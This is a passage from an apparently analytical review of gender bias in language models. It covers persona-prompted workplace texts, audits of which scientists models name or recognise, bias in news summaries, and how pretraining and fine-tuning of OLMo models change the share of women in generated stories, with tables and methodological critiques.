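Kumar and colleagues studied personality and gender using 50 occupations in India, half stereotypically male and half stereotypically female. Six models wrote short documents in the role of a worker, such as a nurse's patient report or a mechanic's repair checklist. For each job, the researchers wrote three baseline prompts, for a man, a woman and a worker of unstated gender. They also wrote prompts that gave the man or woman one of 18 personality descriptions, a high and a low version of each of nine traits. Across English and Hindi, this produced 3,900 texts per model and 23,400 in all.

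Kumar and colleagues scored each sentence by whether its meaning was closer to a set of stereotypically male sentences or a set of stereotypically female ones. Each text received the score of its most extreme sentence. The table shows the percentage of texts that leaned male.

| Model | English, baseline | English, with personality | Hindi, baseline | Hindi, with personality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
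| GPT-5 nano | 57 | 65 | 77 | 78 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56 | 69 | 60 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 61 | 63 | 59 | 64 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 55 | 56 | 62 | 64 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 33 | 54 | 54 | 56 |
| Falcon Mamba 7B | 39 | 51 | 46 | 59 |

Falcon Mamba's baseline texts leaned female in both languages and Gemma's did in English, although Kumar and colleagues describe the baseline as consistently male-leaning. Each baseline figure comes from about 150 texts and could be off by eight percentage points, so several of the English figures are compatible with an even split. Adding a personality raised the male share for every combination of model and language, though by less than half a point for Mixtral in English.

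Good and bad traits both shifted the wording toward the male side. Machiavellianism and psychopathy did so by about as much as agreeableness, honesty and conscientiousness. Openness and emotionality shifted it toward the female side.

The gap between men's and women's texts from otherwise identical prompts is a better sign of stereotyping than whether a text leans male. If a female mechanic's report sounds more "male" because she is ruthless, it departs from the stereotype of women. Men's texts leaned more male than those of workers with no stated gender, and women's leaned more female.

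Hindi verbs mark gender, so the word lists used for the Hindi scores include separate masculine and feminine forms of ordinary verbs such as "went" and "came". A man's report could lean male because of its grammar alone. The English lists also contain odd choices, such as "knight" on the male side and "diabetic" on the female side.

Three annotators compared 100 pairs of texts, each pair matched by job and gender, and chose the more stereotyped text in each. They picked the text generated with a personality prompt over the baseline in 66% of English pairs and 72% of Hindi pairs. This supports the claim that personality prompts can increase stereotyping, though the annotators could not rate a pair as equal.

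Some published examples show differences that word counts would miss. Llama 3.3 wrote task lists for a female and a male domestic worker, both with high psychopathy. The woman secretly sells the household's cooking oil and plans to give her employer a stomach ache, while the man orders biryani at the household's expense and openly refuses to clean. These lists contrast covert with open aggression, but two chosen texts cannot show how common this difference is.

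### Texts with little or no difference

Some kinds of text don't show these patterns. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) found no broad gender difference in agentic or communal words in German résumés written by language models. *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026) measured the share of agentic sentences in essays about biographies of women and men. With a neutral prompt, the share was 61.0% for men and 59.1% for women, a difference that could be due to chance. With a deliberately biased prompt, the share fell to 28.8% for women and rose slightly to 63.1% for men.

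Mickel and colleagues may have found clear differences between women and men because the models they studied invented whole lives. This leaves more room for stereotypes than writing a résumé, which has a fixed form, or an essay about an existing biography, which has to match the facts. No one has tested this explanation by giving the same models all three tasks.

Details other than gender also change a description. Gadhia and colleagues found that giving a fictional worker a university education made the text about half a standard deviation more favourable, whether or not the prompt stated the worker's gender.

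### When a difference is a harm

Mickel and colleagues link their word groups to harm by citing research on people, workplaces and the media. They cite studies finding that people stereotype women as empathetic and that describing women as passionate can count against them at work. They argue that words such as "advocate" and "diversity" place responsibility for fixing inequality on women instead of institutions. They also cite criticism that media stories about "inspirational" women credit success to individual effort and ignore the obstacles to it.

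The experiment measured differences in wording but did not test how the generated biographies affect readers, so the harm is inferred from the cited research. This inference is strongest for empathy, which directly matches a documented stereotype. It is weaker for inspiration, because the lists for female software engineers also contain "barriers", "discrimination" and "underrepresented". Texts with those words do mention obstacles, although they may still present overcoming them as a personal achievement.

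Some of the differences may also reflect real experience. Many women in software have faced barriers that their male colleagues did not, and a biography that mentions those barriers could be more truthful than one that leaves them out. In the first version of their paper, Mickel and colleagues warn that making descriptions of different groups more alike can erase the history of inequality. They also accept that a difference would not be a problem if it came only from words such as "wife" and "husband".

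Mickel and colleagues argue that advocacy in one woman's biography need not be a problem, but that a pattern across thousands of biographies can turn it into an expectation of women. The distinction is reasonable, but it does not show whether the models exaggerate. The researchers had no real-world data on descriptions comparable to labour statistics, so they compared the models' texts only with each other. Real biographies of women and men in the same jobs could show whether female engineers mention advocacy or yoga as often as the generated biographies do.

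Other differences may be harmless. In *Measuring Machine Learning Harms from Stereotypes*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025) used surveys about image search to show that not all of a system's errors reflect stereotypes and that people find some errors more harmful than others. Using a language model to judge which differences are harmful may not settle the question, since Le Jeune and colleagues found that models rate gender associations as more harmful than people do.

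Under Corvi and colleagues' stricter definition, a text causes representational harm only if it helps entrench a harmful social hierarchy. None of the three studies of descriptions shows that this happens. Muthukumarana and colleagues argue that a child's gender should not systematically narrow the roles and abilities in the stories they hear, but they state that their results do not establish psychological harm or show that the models are more stereotyped than human authors. Kumar and colleagues did not measure effects on users.

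## Audits of real people named or left out

Researchers can check a list of leading physicists name by name, which they can't do with a made-up story. They can see whether each name belongs to a real physicist and which equally qualified physicists are missing.

Fame complicates audits of real people in a way that does not arise with invented characters. A list of leading physicists should favour people with many citations, long careers and major prizes, and men are often more common among those people than in the field as a whole. Fame is therefore a confounder, a factor linked both to gender and to whether the model names someone. A mostly male list may result from a preference for men, a preference for famous people, or both.

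### Six models and a month of physicists

Barolo, Valentin and colleagues (2025), in *Whose Name Comes Up?*, asked six open-weight models to recommend physicists across five tasks. The models, which anyone can download, were two sizes each of Meta's Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, plus one each of Google's Gemma 2 and Mistral's Mixtral.

| Task | Versions |
|---|---|
| Most influential physicists | Top 5; top 100 |
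| Experts in a subfield | Physics education research; condensed matter and materials physics |
| Experts from a period | 1950s; 2000s |
| Experts at a career stage | Early-career; senior |
| "Statistical twins", people with a similar academic profile to a named person | Five pairs of names, each with a woman and a man |

Barolo and colleagues ran every prompt three times a day for 31 days, from December 2024 to January 2025, at a temperature of 0. They then looked up the names in the records of the American Physical Society (APS), which cover about 468,000 authors since 1893, and used software to estimate gender from first names. In a check on 460 authors, the software identified 98% of the women and 90% of the men.

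Men made up 70% to 90% of the recommendations in most tasks and models. Averaged over all tasks, the gender distribution was close to that of APS authors. Men were somewhat over-represented and women slightly over-represented, because names that the software considered neutral or could not classify made up a smaller share of the recommendations than of the APS records. The ratio of women to men may therefore have been close to that among APS authors.

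Results differed between tasks in ways the averages don't show. When asked for the top five physicists, four of the six models (all but the smaller Llama 3 and the larger Llama 3.1) named only men. An all-male top five is weak evidence on its own, since five people drawn at random from a field with 14% women would all be men 47% of the time. Repeating the request for a month adds little, because three of those four models returned the same five names every time.

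Comparing the two subfields is a better test. Women are 32% of authors in physics education research, the highest share in any APS subfield, and 14% in condensed matter and materials physics, the largest subfield. A model that follows the make-up of each subfield should therefore name more women in physics education research. Barolo and colleagues report that Mixtral, both sizes of Llama 3.1 and the larger Llama 3 did so.

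The evidence is firm for only two of those four, the larger Llama models. Among the names they gave for physics education, 90% and 72% matched an APS author, compared with only 32% for Mixtral. The smaller Llama 3.1 produced no complete list for condensed matter, so its two shares are not comparable under the study's own rules. The smaller Llama 3 gave usable lists for both subfields and did not have more women in physics education.

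In the twins task, the two larger Llama models named a higher proportion of women than the APS share when the reference person was a woman. The reference people included politicians and television characters, for whom a physicist "twin" makes little sense. Asked for a twin of Kamala Harris, the larger Llama 3.1 returned women of colour in influential positions in their fields. The name alone, or what the model associates with it, evidently affected the gender of the people listed.

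Twins of a randomly chosen female physicist also ranked lower by citations than those of a randomly chosen male one, averaging the 46th percentile of APS authors compared with the 71st. This gap may reflect differences in the two physicists' records rather than their gender. For made-up names, which have no record, the average was the 74th percentile for both the woman and the man, although individual models differed widely in both directions.

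Fame had a much clearer effect than gender. The people in the top-five lists ranked at the 91st percentile for citations on average, and nearly half of Gemma 2's recommendations were Nobel laureates. Even when asked for early-career physicists, the models named people whose careers averaged 12.6 years, above the study's ten-year limit for that stage. A model that favors established physicists will tend to reproduce the gender balance of an older, more male generation. The audit compared the people named with all APS authors, so it cannot separate this effect from a bias toward men.

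### Forty-three models in six disciplines

Sánchez-Guzmán, Eberhard and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Name Comes Up?*, extended the work to 43 models and six disciplines. The two audits share a main title and one author, so they are not fully independent. Another paper in the series, also titled *Whose Name Comes Up?* (Espín-Noboa and Méndez, 2026), tested 22 models and found that the changes users can make redistribute errors without fixing them.

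Each prompt gave the model the role of a PhD student looking for an advisor or a director looking to hire, based in Canada, Ecuador, Germany, Japan or South Africa. It then asked for one, five or ten junior or senior professors in a given subfield. There were 2,160 prompts, counting the English, German and Spanish versions. Ten runs on each model produced 928,800 replies, of which 86% were usable.

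A regression then estimated how much of the variation in each score was due to each part of the prompt and how much to the choice of model. The table lists the largest factor for some of the scores.

| Score | Largest factor | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|
| Reply is usable | Model | 41% |
| Model refuses | Model | 37% |
| Same names on repeated runs | Model | 25% |
| People work in the requested field | Number of names | 24% |
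| People are at the requested career stage | Requested career stage | 31% |
| People work in the requested country | Country in the prompt | 22% |
| Gender parity with the field | Number of names | 16% |

The choice of model therefore mostly determined whether a user got a proper list, and the request mostly determined who was on it. The language of the prompt and the user's role had almost no effect.

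The result for gender parity is less informative than it looks. Parity here means how closely a list matches the gender shares of the field, and a list with one name cannot match any field that contains both women and men. Suppose a field has 20% women and a program picks people from it at random. If it picks one person, the list is 20 points from the field's share if that person is a man and 80 points if that person is a woman, for an average of 32 points. If it picks ten people, the average distance falls to about 10 points, although the program is equally fair in both cases.

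In the audit, asking for ten names instead of one raised gender parity by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. Random picking would produce an increase of roughly that size, and Sánchez-Guzmán and colleagues describe the effect as structural. Longer lists were also less accurate, with the share of people from the right field 42 percentage points lower for ten names than for one.

The audit also scored gender diversity, using Shannon entropy. For a list with a share p of women and the rest men, this is

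H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

It is 1 for an even split and 0 for a list with one gender. Like the distance from an equal split and the parity score, it does not show which gender is missing. Asking for a senior professor gave less gender diversity than asking for a junior one, which fits a larger share of men in the senior generation. Of the user details in the prompt, country had the largest effect. The study's text reports more gender diversity for Japan than for Germany, but a chart caption reports less.

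The audit compared the lists with 6.7 million researchers in the Semantic Scholar database. Many of their names do not reveal a gender, which is a further problem.

| Field | Women among all researchers | Women among those with a known gender |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 15.8% | 19.7% |
| Physics | 16.9% | 23.6% |
| Computer science | 18.5% | 21.2% |
| Biology | 30.5% | 40.0% |
| Sociology | 37.6% | 40.2% |
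| Psychology | 38.2% | 44.4% |

A 20% share of women in a list of physicists is above the first figure for physics and below the second. These researchers also include everyone who published, from doctoral students upward, while the models were prompted to name professors. Even a perfect list of senior professors could therefore score badly on parity.

### Matching the field or its most cited members

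*Who Gets Recommended?* used a different reference and found no gender bias. It asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and the Chinese model GLM-4 for 50 important scholars in each of four areas: machine learning, deep learning, reinforcement learning and natural language processing. The researchers compared the answers with their own list of 50 important scholars per area. They had made this list by sorting scholars by citations and then screening them by hand, so it already reflects the effect of fame.

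A hypothetical field shows how much the choice matters. Of its 10,000 researchers, 20% are women, but only 8 of the 100 most cited are women. Two models each list 100 leading researchers.

| Reference | Women in the reference | Model A, 20 women | Model B, 8 women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole field | 20% | Matches | 12 points too few |
| 100 most cited | 8% | 12 points too many | Matches |

Model B leaves out women when compared with the whole field, while model A over-represents them when compared with the most cited researchers. The right reference depends on the request. The most cited members are closer to what a user wants when asking for "leading researchers", and the whole field is closer when the request is for "people who work in this field". Research cited in *Who Gets Cited?* has found that women's papers receive fewer citations on average, which makes citations an imperfect standard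 of merit. A list that matches the most cited researchers reproduces that difference.

The finding of no bias also rests on few people. If the benchmark had 20 women among 200 scholars and a model listed 10 among 200, the usual chi-square test would narrowly miss statistical significance, even though the number of women had halved. The observed gender shares were almost identical to the benchmark's, which makes a large gap unlikely, but the test cannot rule out a moderate one.

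Matching totals can also hide who is missing. Model B's list has the same number of women as the top 100, but they may be different women.

| Researchers in the top 100 | Number | Named by model B | Chance of a place on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 92 | 75 | 82% |
| Women | 8 | 4 | 50% |

The list's other 21 names are 17 men and 4 women from outside the top 100. They bring the totals to exactly 92 men and 8 women, although a highly cited woman was much less likely to appear than a highly cited man. Only comparing individuals reveals this difference. With eight women, it could be due to chance, so the comparison needs far more people than one list contains.

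### Which physicists a model can identify

Liu, Elekes and colleagues (2025), in *Unequal Scientific Recognition in the Age of LLMs*, tested whether GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro recognised 100,000 physicists. They gave each model a physicist's name and asked for the person's research areas, affiliations, collaborators and main contributions. They told the model to reply "Not recognized" if it could not identify the person. They counted a physicist as recognised if the details were correct.

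All three models recognised men more often than women. The gap remained after Liu and colleagues adjusted for citations, productivity and career stage. It was smaller among the most influential physicists but did not disappear. The models also recognised men more often in health sciences, social sciences and education, where women are better represented than in physics.

A model may have correct information about a woman and still leave her off a list of recommendations. But it is unlikely to list someone it has learned almost nothing about, so recognising fewer women than men can lead it to recommend fewer women, even if it is equally likely to recommend the women and men it does recognise.

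Liu and colleagues also used Wikipedia as a baseline. After the same adjustments, they found no significant difference between women's and men's chances of having a Wikipedia page, and they conclude that the models amplify gender disparities relative to Wikipedia. The comparison doesn't establish this, because the study measures gaps in percentage points, which depend on how common the outcome is. Suppose women's odds are 20% lower than men's in two sources. A source that covers 30% of men would cover 25.5% of women, a gap of 4.5 points, but a source that covers 1% of men would have a gap of only 0.2 points. Wikipedia probably has pages on a small fraction of these physicists, so a similar disadvantage would be much harder to detect there.

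Earlier evidence also contradicts the idea that Wikipedia is neutral. *Female scholars need to achieve more for equal public recognition* (2019) found that, at every level of achievement, women in physics, economics and philosophy were less likely than men to have a Wikipedia page. The two studies used different samples, and Wikipedia's coverage may have changed between them.

A Wikipedia page seems to help a model recognise someone. Physicists with a page had recognition rates 7 to 11 percentage points higher, depending on the model, after adjustment for impact and career stage. Liu and colleagues also examined 53 physicists whose pages first appeared between the training cutoffs of Claude 3 and Claude 3.5. Their chance of recognition was 27 points higher than that of similar physicists (95% interval 17 to 37). The researchers interpret this as a causal effect of the page. But people often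 get a page because of a prize or discovery that also brings news coverage, and the newer model could have learned about them from that coverage.

Adjusting for citations does not fully remove fame from the comparison either. In *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, Li and Shi (2026) asked 36 models about 4,685 people, tools, methods and other subjects. Citation measures explained only about a fifth of the variation in whether models recognised a researcher; an earlier study by Li found about a third. Much of the rest depended on whether the researcher was associated with something that had a distinctive name, such as a method or an award-winning paper. On average, 40% of the models recognised an ordinary working researcher, while 92% recognised a named machine-learning method.

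Two physicists with the same number of citations can therefore differ greatly in how much text connects their names to their work. If equally cited men more often have a method named after them or receive the public credit for a joint project, that difference explains part of the adjusted gender gap. That part would not reflect a separate tendency of the models to overlook women, although the women would still be missing from the answers. Credit might itself depend on gender, and adjusting for it would then hide one way women become less visible.

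### Changing only the authors' gender

An experiment can remove the effect of fame by replacing real names with invented ones. *Who Gets Cited?* did this with 660 research articles from 22 fields. Each model received an article's title and abstract, and 20, 30 or 48 papers that the article had cited. In the main experiments, the model picked the ten most relevant papers. The papers were real, but each was given invented authors who were either all female or all male.

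The design compares each paper with itself. In a pool of 20 where women wrote five papers, for example, the experiment used four versions of the pool, so every paper appeared once with women's names and three times with men's. The researcher then corrected for the number of appearances. If S is how often the model selected papers by one gender and E is how often they appeared, the normalised selection difference is

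NSD = (S_men/E_men − S_women/E_women) / (S_men/E_men + S_women/E_women)

An NSD of 0.03 means that the model picked papers with male authors at a rate about 6% higher than papers with female authors (1.03/0.97 ≈ 1.06). The next table converts the published averages the same way.

| Model | When most papers had male authors | When most papers had female authors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Men 6% more often | Men 4% more often |
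| GPT-4o mini | Men 2% more often | Men 2% more often |
| Claude Haiku | Men 3% more often | Women 6% more often |
| Claude Sonnet | Men 4% more often | Women 4% more often |

GPT-4o favoured men in both cases. The two Claude models favoured whichever gender was in the majority, and GPT-4o mini showed no significant bias in most conditions. The differences are small, but the authors' fame and the quality of the papers cannot explain them. In a field where men write most of the papers, all four models would lean toward men, even those with no fixed preference for them.

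None of the models showed a significant gap when half the papers had female authors. This is hard to reconcile with a simple preference for men in GPT-4o, which should also produce a gap in a balanced pool. The share of female authors in the pool seems to affect how the model uses the names, but the experiment does not show why.

### Why the audits disagree

Each audit answers a different question about gender, and most of the disagreement comes from what it compares the output with.

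| What the model did | Comparison | Role of fame | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed physicists from memory | All APS authors | Not controlled | Mostly men, close to the APS share on average |
| Listed AI researchers from memory | Highly cited researchers | Built into the reference | No significant difference |
| Chose from supplied papers | The same papers with the other gender's names | Removed | Small biases that differ by model |
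| Identified physicists by name | Physicists with similar citations and career stage | Partly controlled | Women recognised less often |

These results are compatible. A model may recognise fewer women than equally cited men but list enough other women to match the field's gender balance. It may also slightly favour men when choosing among papers whose authors it has never encountered. The first two designs measure the gender balance of the whole list, which is what a reader sees. The last two test whether gender matters for otherwise similar people or papers, which is closer to what people usually mean by discrimination.

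The evidence for a gender gap between similar individuals is stronger than the evidence that lists contain a smaller share of women than the field does. The recognition study covers far more people than any list, and the reference experiment controls best for fame. But both studies tested models from 2024, while the newest models in the 43-model audit are from 2025.

### People dropped from summaries and people added to them

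Prominence is a confounder in summaries too. If a news article is about a male minister and briefly quotes a female shopkeeper, a good summary may keep only the minister. If a test set had many such articles, a summariser would look biased against women even if it was only keeping the main person in each story.

Steen and Markert's *Bias in News Summarization* avoids this problem by swapping names and pronouns, which makes women and men equally likely to have the important roles. After the swaps, Steen and Markert found no evidence that gender affected who stayed in the summaries.

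Steen and Markert separately measured hallucination bias. Summaries sometimes include people who are not in the source, an error called hallucination, and hallucination bias is a difference in how often these added people are women or men. Here they did find evidence of gender bias, although the source texts were balanced.

Combining the two kinds of error could hide the second. Suppose that 1,000 summaries each keep three women and three men from a balanced source, and that the model also adds 30 people across all of them, 24 of them men. Women make up 20% of the added people but 49.9% of everyone named in the summaries.

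The two results fit the difference between selecting people and inventing them. The model can use a person's importance in the source text to select whom to keep, but it has no such guide when it adds someone who isn't in the source, much as when it writes a story.

Most of the names that Mixtral listed as experts in physics education did not match any APS author. Some may be real people who published elsewhere, but others may not exist. If an audit counts them all, an invented woman can offset the omission of a real one, and the list will look more balanced without making any real physicist more visible.

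## Tracing the pattern through training

The excess of women in invented stories and the stereotyped order of jobs could have different causes. A model might learn the order of jobs from the text in the first phase of training and acquire the excess of women later, when developers turn it into an assistant. Outside researchers cannot test this on GPT-4o or Claude, because the developers do not publish the training data or the intermediate versions. The Allen Institute for AI publishes both for its OLMo models, so most of the direct evidence comes from those models.

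### Women in the training text

Thaler and colleagues studied OLMo 7B, an early member of the family, which was trained on 2.46 trillion tokens from the Dolma text collection. For each of 220 occupations, they sampled 100,000 documents that mention it and counted gendered words, such as "she" and "husband", in the sentences that name the job. Female words outnumbered male ones for only 28 occupations. The female share was highest for "homemaker", at 84.8%.

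The average distance from an equal split was 0.25. In construction it was 0.37, so only about 13% of the gendered words were female. Cleaning and healthcare support, which people stereotype as women's work, were almost evenly split because women are scarce in the text as a whole.

These counts are only a rough guide to the workers' gender. For example, "The surgeon thanked her husband" adds one female word and one male word, although the surgeon is a woman. The list of occupations also includes "actor" and "waiter" but not "actress" or "waitress", so it misses many of the women in those jobs.

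The base version of OLMo 7B then continued openings such as "On a typical day, the carpenter". Women's share in its continuations was on average 8.5 percentage points lower than in Dolma, and the average distance from an equal split rose from 0.25 to 0.35, so the model amplified the imbalance in its training text. Occupations with more women in Dolma also tended to have more women in the output, across prompt types and decoding settings.

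Some of the amplification may come from how the words were counted. Thaler and colleagues discarded generated texts that contained both male and female words, but they describe no such rule for Dolma. Suppose 100 sentences each describe a plumber, 80 of them men and 20 women, using one gendered word per plumber. Half the sentences in each group also use one gendered word for a relative of the other gender. Counting every word gives 90 male words and 60 female ones, so 40% are female. Dropping the mixed sentences from the same text leaves 40 male words and 10 female ones, which lowers the female share to 20%.

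### Two rounds of fine-tuning

OLMo 7B also has two post-trained versions. The SFT version went through supervised fine-tuning, and the Instruct version started from SFT and went through preference training. The table shows, in percentage points, how far women's share in each version's output was above or below their share in Dolma.

| Sector | Base | SFT | Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life and social science | −5.4 | +31.6 | +51.8 |
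| Architecture and engineering | −7.1 | +20.7 | +50.9 |
| Management | −5.8 | +17.8 | +44.0 |
| Healthcare practitioners | −12.6 | +19.1 | +37.0 |
| Cleaning | +2.7 | +11.2 | +29.3 |
| Transportation | −11.2 | +2.6 | +22.2 |
| Construction and extraction | −7.3 | +4.9 | +10.0 |
| Installation and repair | −14.1 | −3.4 | +7.1 |
| Published average | −8.5 | +10.5 | +27.1 |

The published average for Instruct looks too low, since the figures for all 22 sectors average about 33 points, but the direction is clear with either average.

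Fine-tuning added the most women in science and engineering and the fewest in manual work. In Dolma, about 26% of the gendered words were female in life and social science, compared with 13% in construction. In the Instruct version's output, the figures were about 81% and 27%, so the gap between the two sectors grew from 13 points to 54.

The Instruct version was also as far from an equal split as the training text, Dolma, with an average distance of 0.25 for both, but many of the imbalances now favoured women. The SFT version was slightly closer, at 0.21.

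### OLMo 3 at four stages

Gadhia and colleagues followed a newer model, the smaller version of OLMo 3, through four stages: the base model, supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. At each stage, the model wrote narratives of up to 300 words about fictional workers in 15 occupations, including carpenter, programmer, doctor and secretary. The prompts specified the worker's job and whether they had attended university. For half of the 19,200 narratives, the prompt also stated the worker's gender; the rest left it open.

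For the open prompts, they used logistic regression to estimate the odds that the worker was a woman at each training stage, holding occupation, education and temperature constant. Compared with the base model, the odds were 2.31 times as high after supervised fine-tuning, 2.77 times as high after preference training and 3.14 times as high after reinforcement learning.

The same odds ratio can change the share of women by very different amounts, depending on the starting share. If a job starts at 50% women, the odds are 1, and multiplying them by 3.14 gives 3.14 women for each man, or about 76% women. If it starts at 5% women, the odds are 5 to 95, or 0.053. Multiplying by 3.14 raises them to 0.165, or about 14% women. The next table applies all three factors to invented starting shares.

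| Women in base model's output | After fine-tuning (× 2.31) | After preference training (× 2.77) | After reinforcement learning (× 3.14) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 3% | 3% |
| 5% | 11% | 13% | 14% |
| 20% | 37% | 41% | 44% |
| 50% | 70% | 73% | 76% |
| 80% | 90% | 92% | 93% |

A general shift toward women can leave male-dominated jobs mostly male, because the differences between OLMo 3's occupations were much larger than the differences between training stages. The odds that a generated person was a woman were 8.21 times as high for a secretary as for an artist, but only 0.016 times as high for a mechanic and 0.006 times as high for a carpenter. If 70% of the base model's artists were women, about 1.4% of its carpenters would be, and tripling the odds would raise that to only about 4%.

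The regression assumes that each stage multiplies the odds by the same factor in every occupation, so it cannot test whether the ranking of occupations changed. The evidence that carpenters and mechanics stayed at the bottom comes from the separate shares for each occupation.

The three odds ratios are also hard to tell apart, because their 95% intervals (1.72 to 3.11, 1.65 to 4.65 and 2.14 to 4.62) overlap heavily. Most of the rise came with supervised fine-tuning. Preference training and reinforcement learning then multiplied the odds ratio by only about 1.20 and 1.13, increases that could be due to chance.

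Two other factors had effects of a similar size. A university education doubled the odds that the worker was a woman. Lower temperatures also raised those odds, which the regression estimated to be about 2.6 times as high at a temperature of 0.2 as at 1.0. This difference is larger than the one between the base model and the fine-tuned version, so someone comparing two models at different temperatures could mistake an effect of temperature for an effect of training.

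### When the prompt states the gender

The prompts that stated a gender show how training changed the variety of the narratives. Gadhia and colleagues converted each narrative into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measured the average distance between narratives from the same prompt, which is larger when their content differs more. The table gives the results in standard deviations. Its last column combines the published estimates to show how much more varied the narratives about women were than those about men.

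| Stage | Change for men since base | Change for women since base | Women minus men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | | | +0.23 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | +0.99 | +0.27 | −0.50 |
| Preference training | +0.69 | +0.03 | −0.44 |
| Reinforcement learning | +0.84 | +0.13 | −0.49 |

The base model's narratives about women were more varied in content than those about men. After post-training, the narratives about men were more varied, by roughly half a standard deviation. The last two changes for women are too small to distinguish from zero.

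Only the content followed this pattern. Gadhia and colleagues measured variety in wording by the overlap of short word sequences, and it increased by similar amounts for both genders. Narratives about both also became less positive, but the drop was smaller for women.

The disadvantage for women did not appear when the model chose the gender. In that half of the experiment, supervised fine-tuning increased the variety of content by 0.91 standard deviations for women and 0.54 for men. A direct comparison showed that the two halves differed by more than chance would explain, but the study does not identify the cause. Asking OLMo 3 for stories about "a woman who is an engineer" may therefore give a narrower range than asking for stories about an engineer and keeping those in which the engineer is a woman.

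### Associations learned early

The stereotyped order of jobs probably comes from the first phase of training. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 780 saved versions of several open models on pairs of sentences, one stereotyped and one not, and recorded which sentence each version gave the higher probability. In the smallest OLMo 2 model, the preference for stereotyped sentences rose most sharply within the first 6.82% of the first phase, then stayed roughly level to the end of post-training.

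The preference for the stereotyped sentence in a pair also tended to be stronger when the pair's stereotyped words occurred together more often in the training text. This correlation appeared within the first few thousand training steps. The biases covered race, religion and other traits as well as gender.

Yahia and colleagues also examined the internal activity of three base models and their post-trained counterparts. They disrupted a model's processing of the word for a group, such as "girl", then restored the undisturbed activity at one point and measured how much of the stereotyped preference returned. Activity from the base model restored the preference in the post-trained model about as well as the post-trained model's own activity did, and the reverse was also true. Post-training therefore seems to have left the underlying associations largely in place. *Alignment Reduces Expressed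 but Not Encoded Gender Bias* (Bouchouchi, Laugel and colleagues, 2026) similarly separates the bias in a model's output from the bias in its internal representations.

The stable scores are consistent with the large rise in women's share in the OLMo stories. The two sentences in each pair describe the same group and differ only in what they attribute to it, so the test doesn't measure how often a model writes about women. Neither do the experiments that state a person's gender and look for the job. Post-training could triple the odds of a female character in every job without changing these scores.

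OLMo 3 fits fairly well with a simple account in which the first phase of training sets the order of jobs by women's share and post-training raises that share in all of them. The older OLMo fits it less well, because its fine-tuning raised women's share far more in science than in construction and weakened the correlation with the training text.

### Two base models that disagree

Chen and colleagues attribute the excess of women to post-training. They gave their story prompt to GPT-2 XL, the largest version of the base model GPT-2, and the main character was a man in 82% of its stories. In stories from GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the main character was more often a woman. The researchers suggest that developers may have tuned newer models to include more women, either on purpose or as a side effect of making the models more helpful and less harmful.

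The comparison cannot isolate the effect of post-training. GPT-2 XL is far smaller than GPT-4o and learned from older and much less varied text. As a base model, it may also have continued the text "Please provide a story opening" instead of following it as an instruction. Any of these differences could affect the characters' gender.

The gap between GPT-2 XL and the newer models also seems too large for post-training as strong as OLMo 3's to explain. Post-training multiplied OLMo 3's odds of a woman by 3.14. The same change would raise GPT-2 XL's share of women from 18% to about 41%, well below the 65% to 80% in the newer models' stories. This estimate is crude because it pools all occupations and applies one model's factor to another.

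OLMo 3 provides more direct evidence that post-training is not the only cause. Its base model already produced a higher share of women than the workforce has in nearly all of the 84 shortlisted jobs. The older OLMo base model underrepresented women in most occupations, so something other than post-training must have changed between the two experiments.

One possible change is in what "base model" means. Near the end of OLMo 3's base training, Ettinger and colleagues added 100 billion tokens to improve skills such as mathematics, coding and answering questions. This material includes example requests with answers, Reddit discussions that GPT-4o mini rewrote as quiz questions, and reasoning written by GPT-4.1 and another OpenAI model. OLMo 3's base model therefore learned from some of the kinds of text used to train assistants. Whether this raised the number of women is unknown, but Gadhia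 and colleagues could test it by running their prompts on the version saved just before this material was added.

The prompts are another possible cause. Thaler and colleagues used short openings that did not mention gender, while Gadhia and colleagues' open prompt told the model to "fill in any missing details (for example: name, gender, ethnicity)". Gao and Kreiss found that mentioning gender in a prompt can shift a model's pronouns away from "he". A similar effect here would make OLMo 3's base model write about women more often than it does in ordinary use.

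### Searching the fine-tuning data

If fine-tuning adds women, the simplest explanation is that its examples contain more of them. This explains part of the change in the older OLMo. In its fine-tuning examples, 61% of the gendered words near occupations were male and 39% were female, a more balanced split than in Dolma. Learning from these examples could therefore raise women's share without producing a female majority.

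The explanation fails in one sector, installation and repair. There, 52% of the gendered words in the fine-tuning examples were female, yet the SFT version wrote about slightly fewer women in those jobs than Dolma contains. The sector has few occupations, so a small number of unusual examples could account for the 52%.

Gadhia and colleagues searched all 2.1 million pairs of requests and answers in OLMo 3's main fine-tuning collection. They found 7.7% more female words than male ones (2,412,130 versus 2,239,724). In most of the 15 occupations, the workers mentioned were more often men. They conclude that neither result can explain why the odds of a woman more than doubled.

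This conclusion is reasonable for the totals, but the search could have missed the relevant examples. Only about one in seven of the requests comes from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations and the largest source of general chat. Most of the others involve mathematics, coding, reasoning puzzles and similar tasks. If stories supplied 5% of all the gendered words and were 75% female, while the other 95% of the words were 50.6% female, female words would outnumber male words by just 7.7% overall. A model could then learn to write stories mostly about women from data that look balanced overall.

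A more specific problem with the count of occupations is that Gadhia and colleagues determined the worker's gender from the user's messages. Fine-tuning usually trains a model to produce only the answers, so the gender of workers in those answers is the most relevant evidence. Ettinger and colleagues replaced the answers from older models, such as GPT-3.5, with new ones from GPT-4.1. If GPT-4.1 includes roughly as many women in its text as GPT-4o does, OLMo 3 could have learned the same tendency from it, even though the users' messages mostly mention men.

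The fine-tuning data also included examples from outside the collection. Gadhia and colleagues describe the fine-tuned version as coming directly from the base model, but according to Ettinger and colleagues, it started from another version that had already learned to reason step by step from those examples. The factor of 2.31 would also include any effect they had.

### How preference data can shift the balance

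Preference training can shift a model's text toward women even when the preferred answers mention men more often. In UltraFeedback, the preference data for the older OLMo, both accepted and rejected answers used more male words than female ones, but the average imbalance was smaller in the accepted answers (12.8%) than in the rejected ones (20.4%). Thaler and colleagues suggest that this difference shifted the Instruct version toward women.

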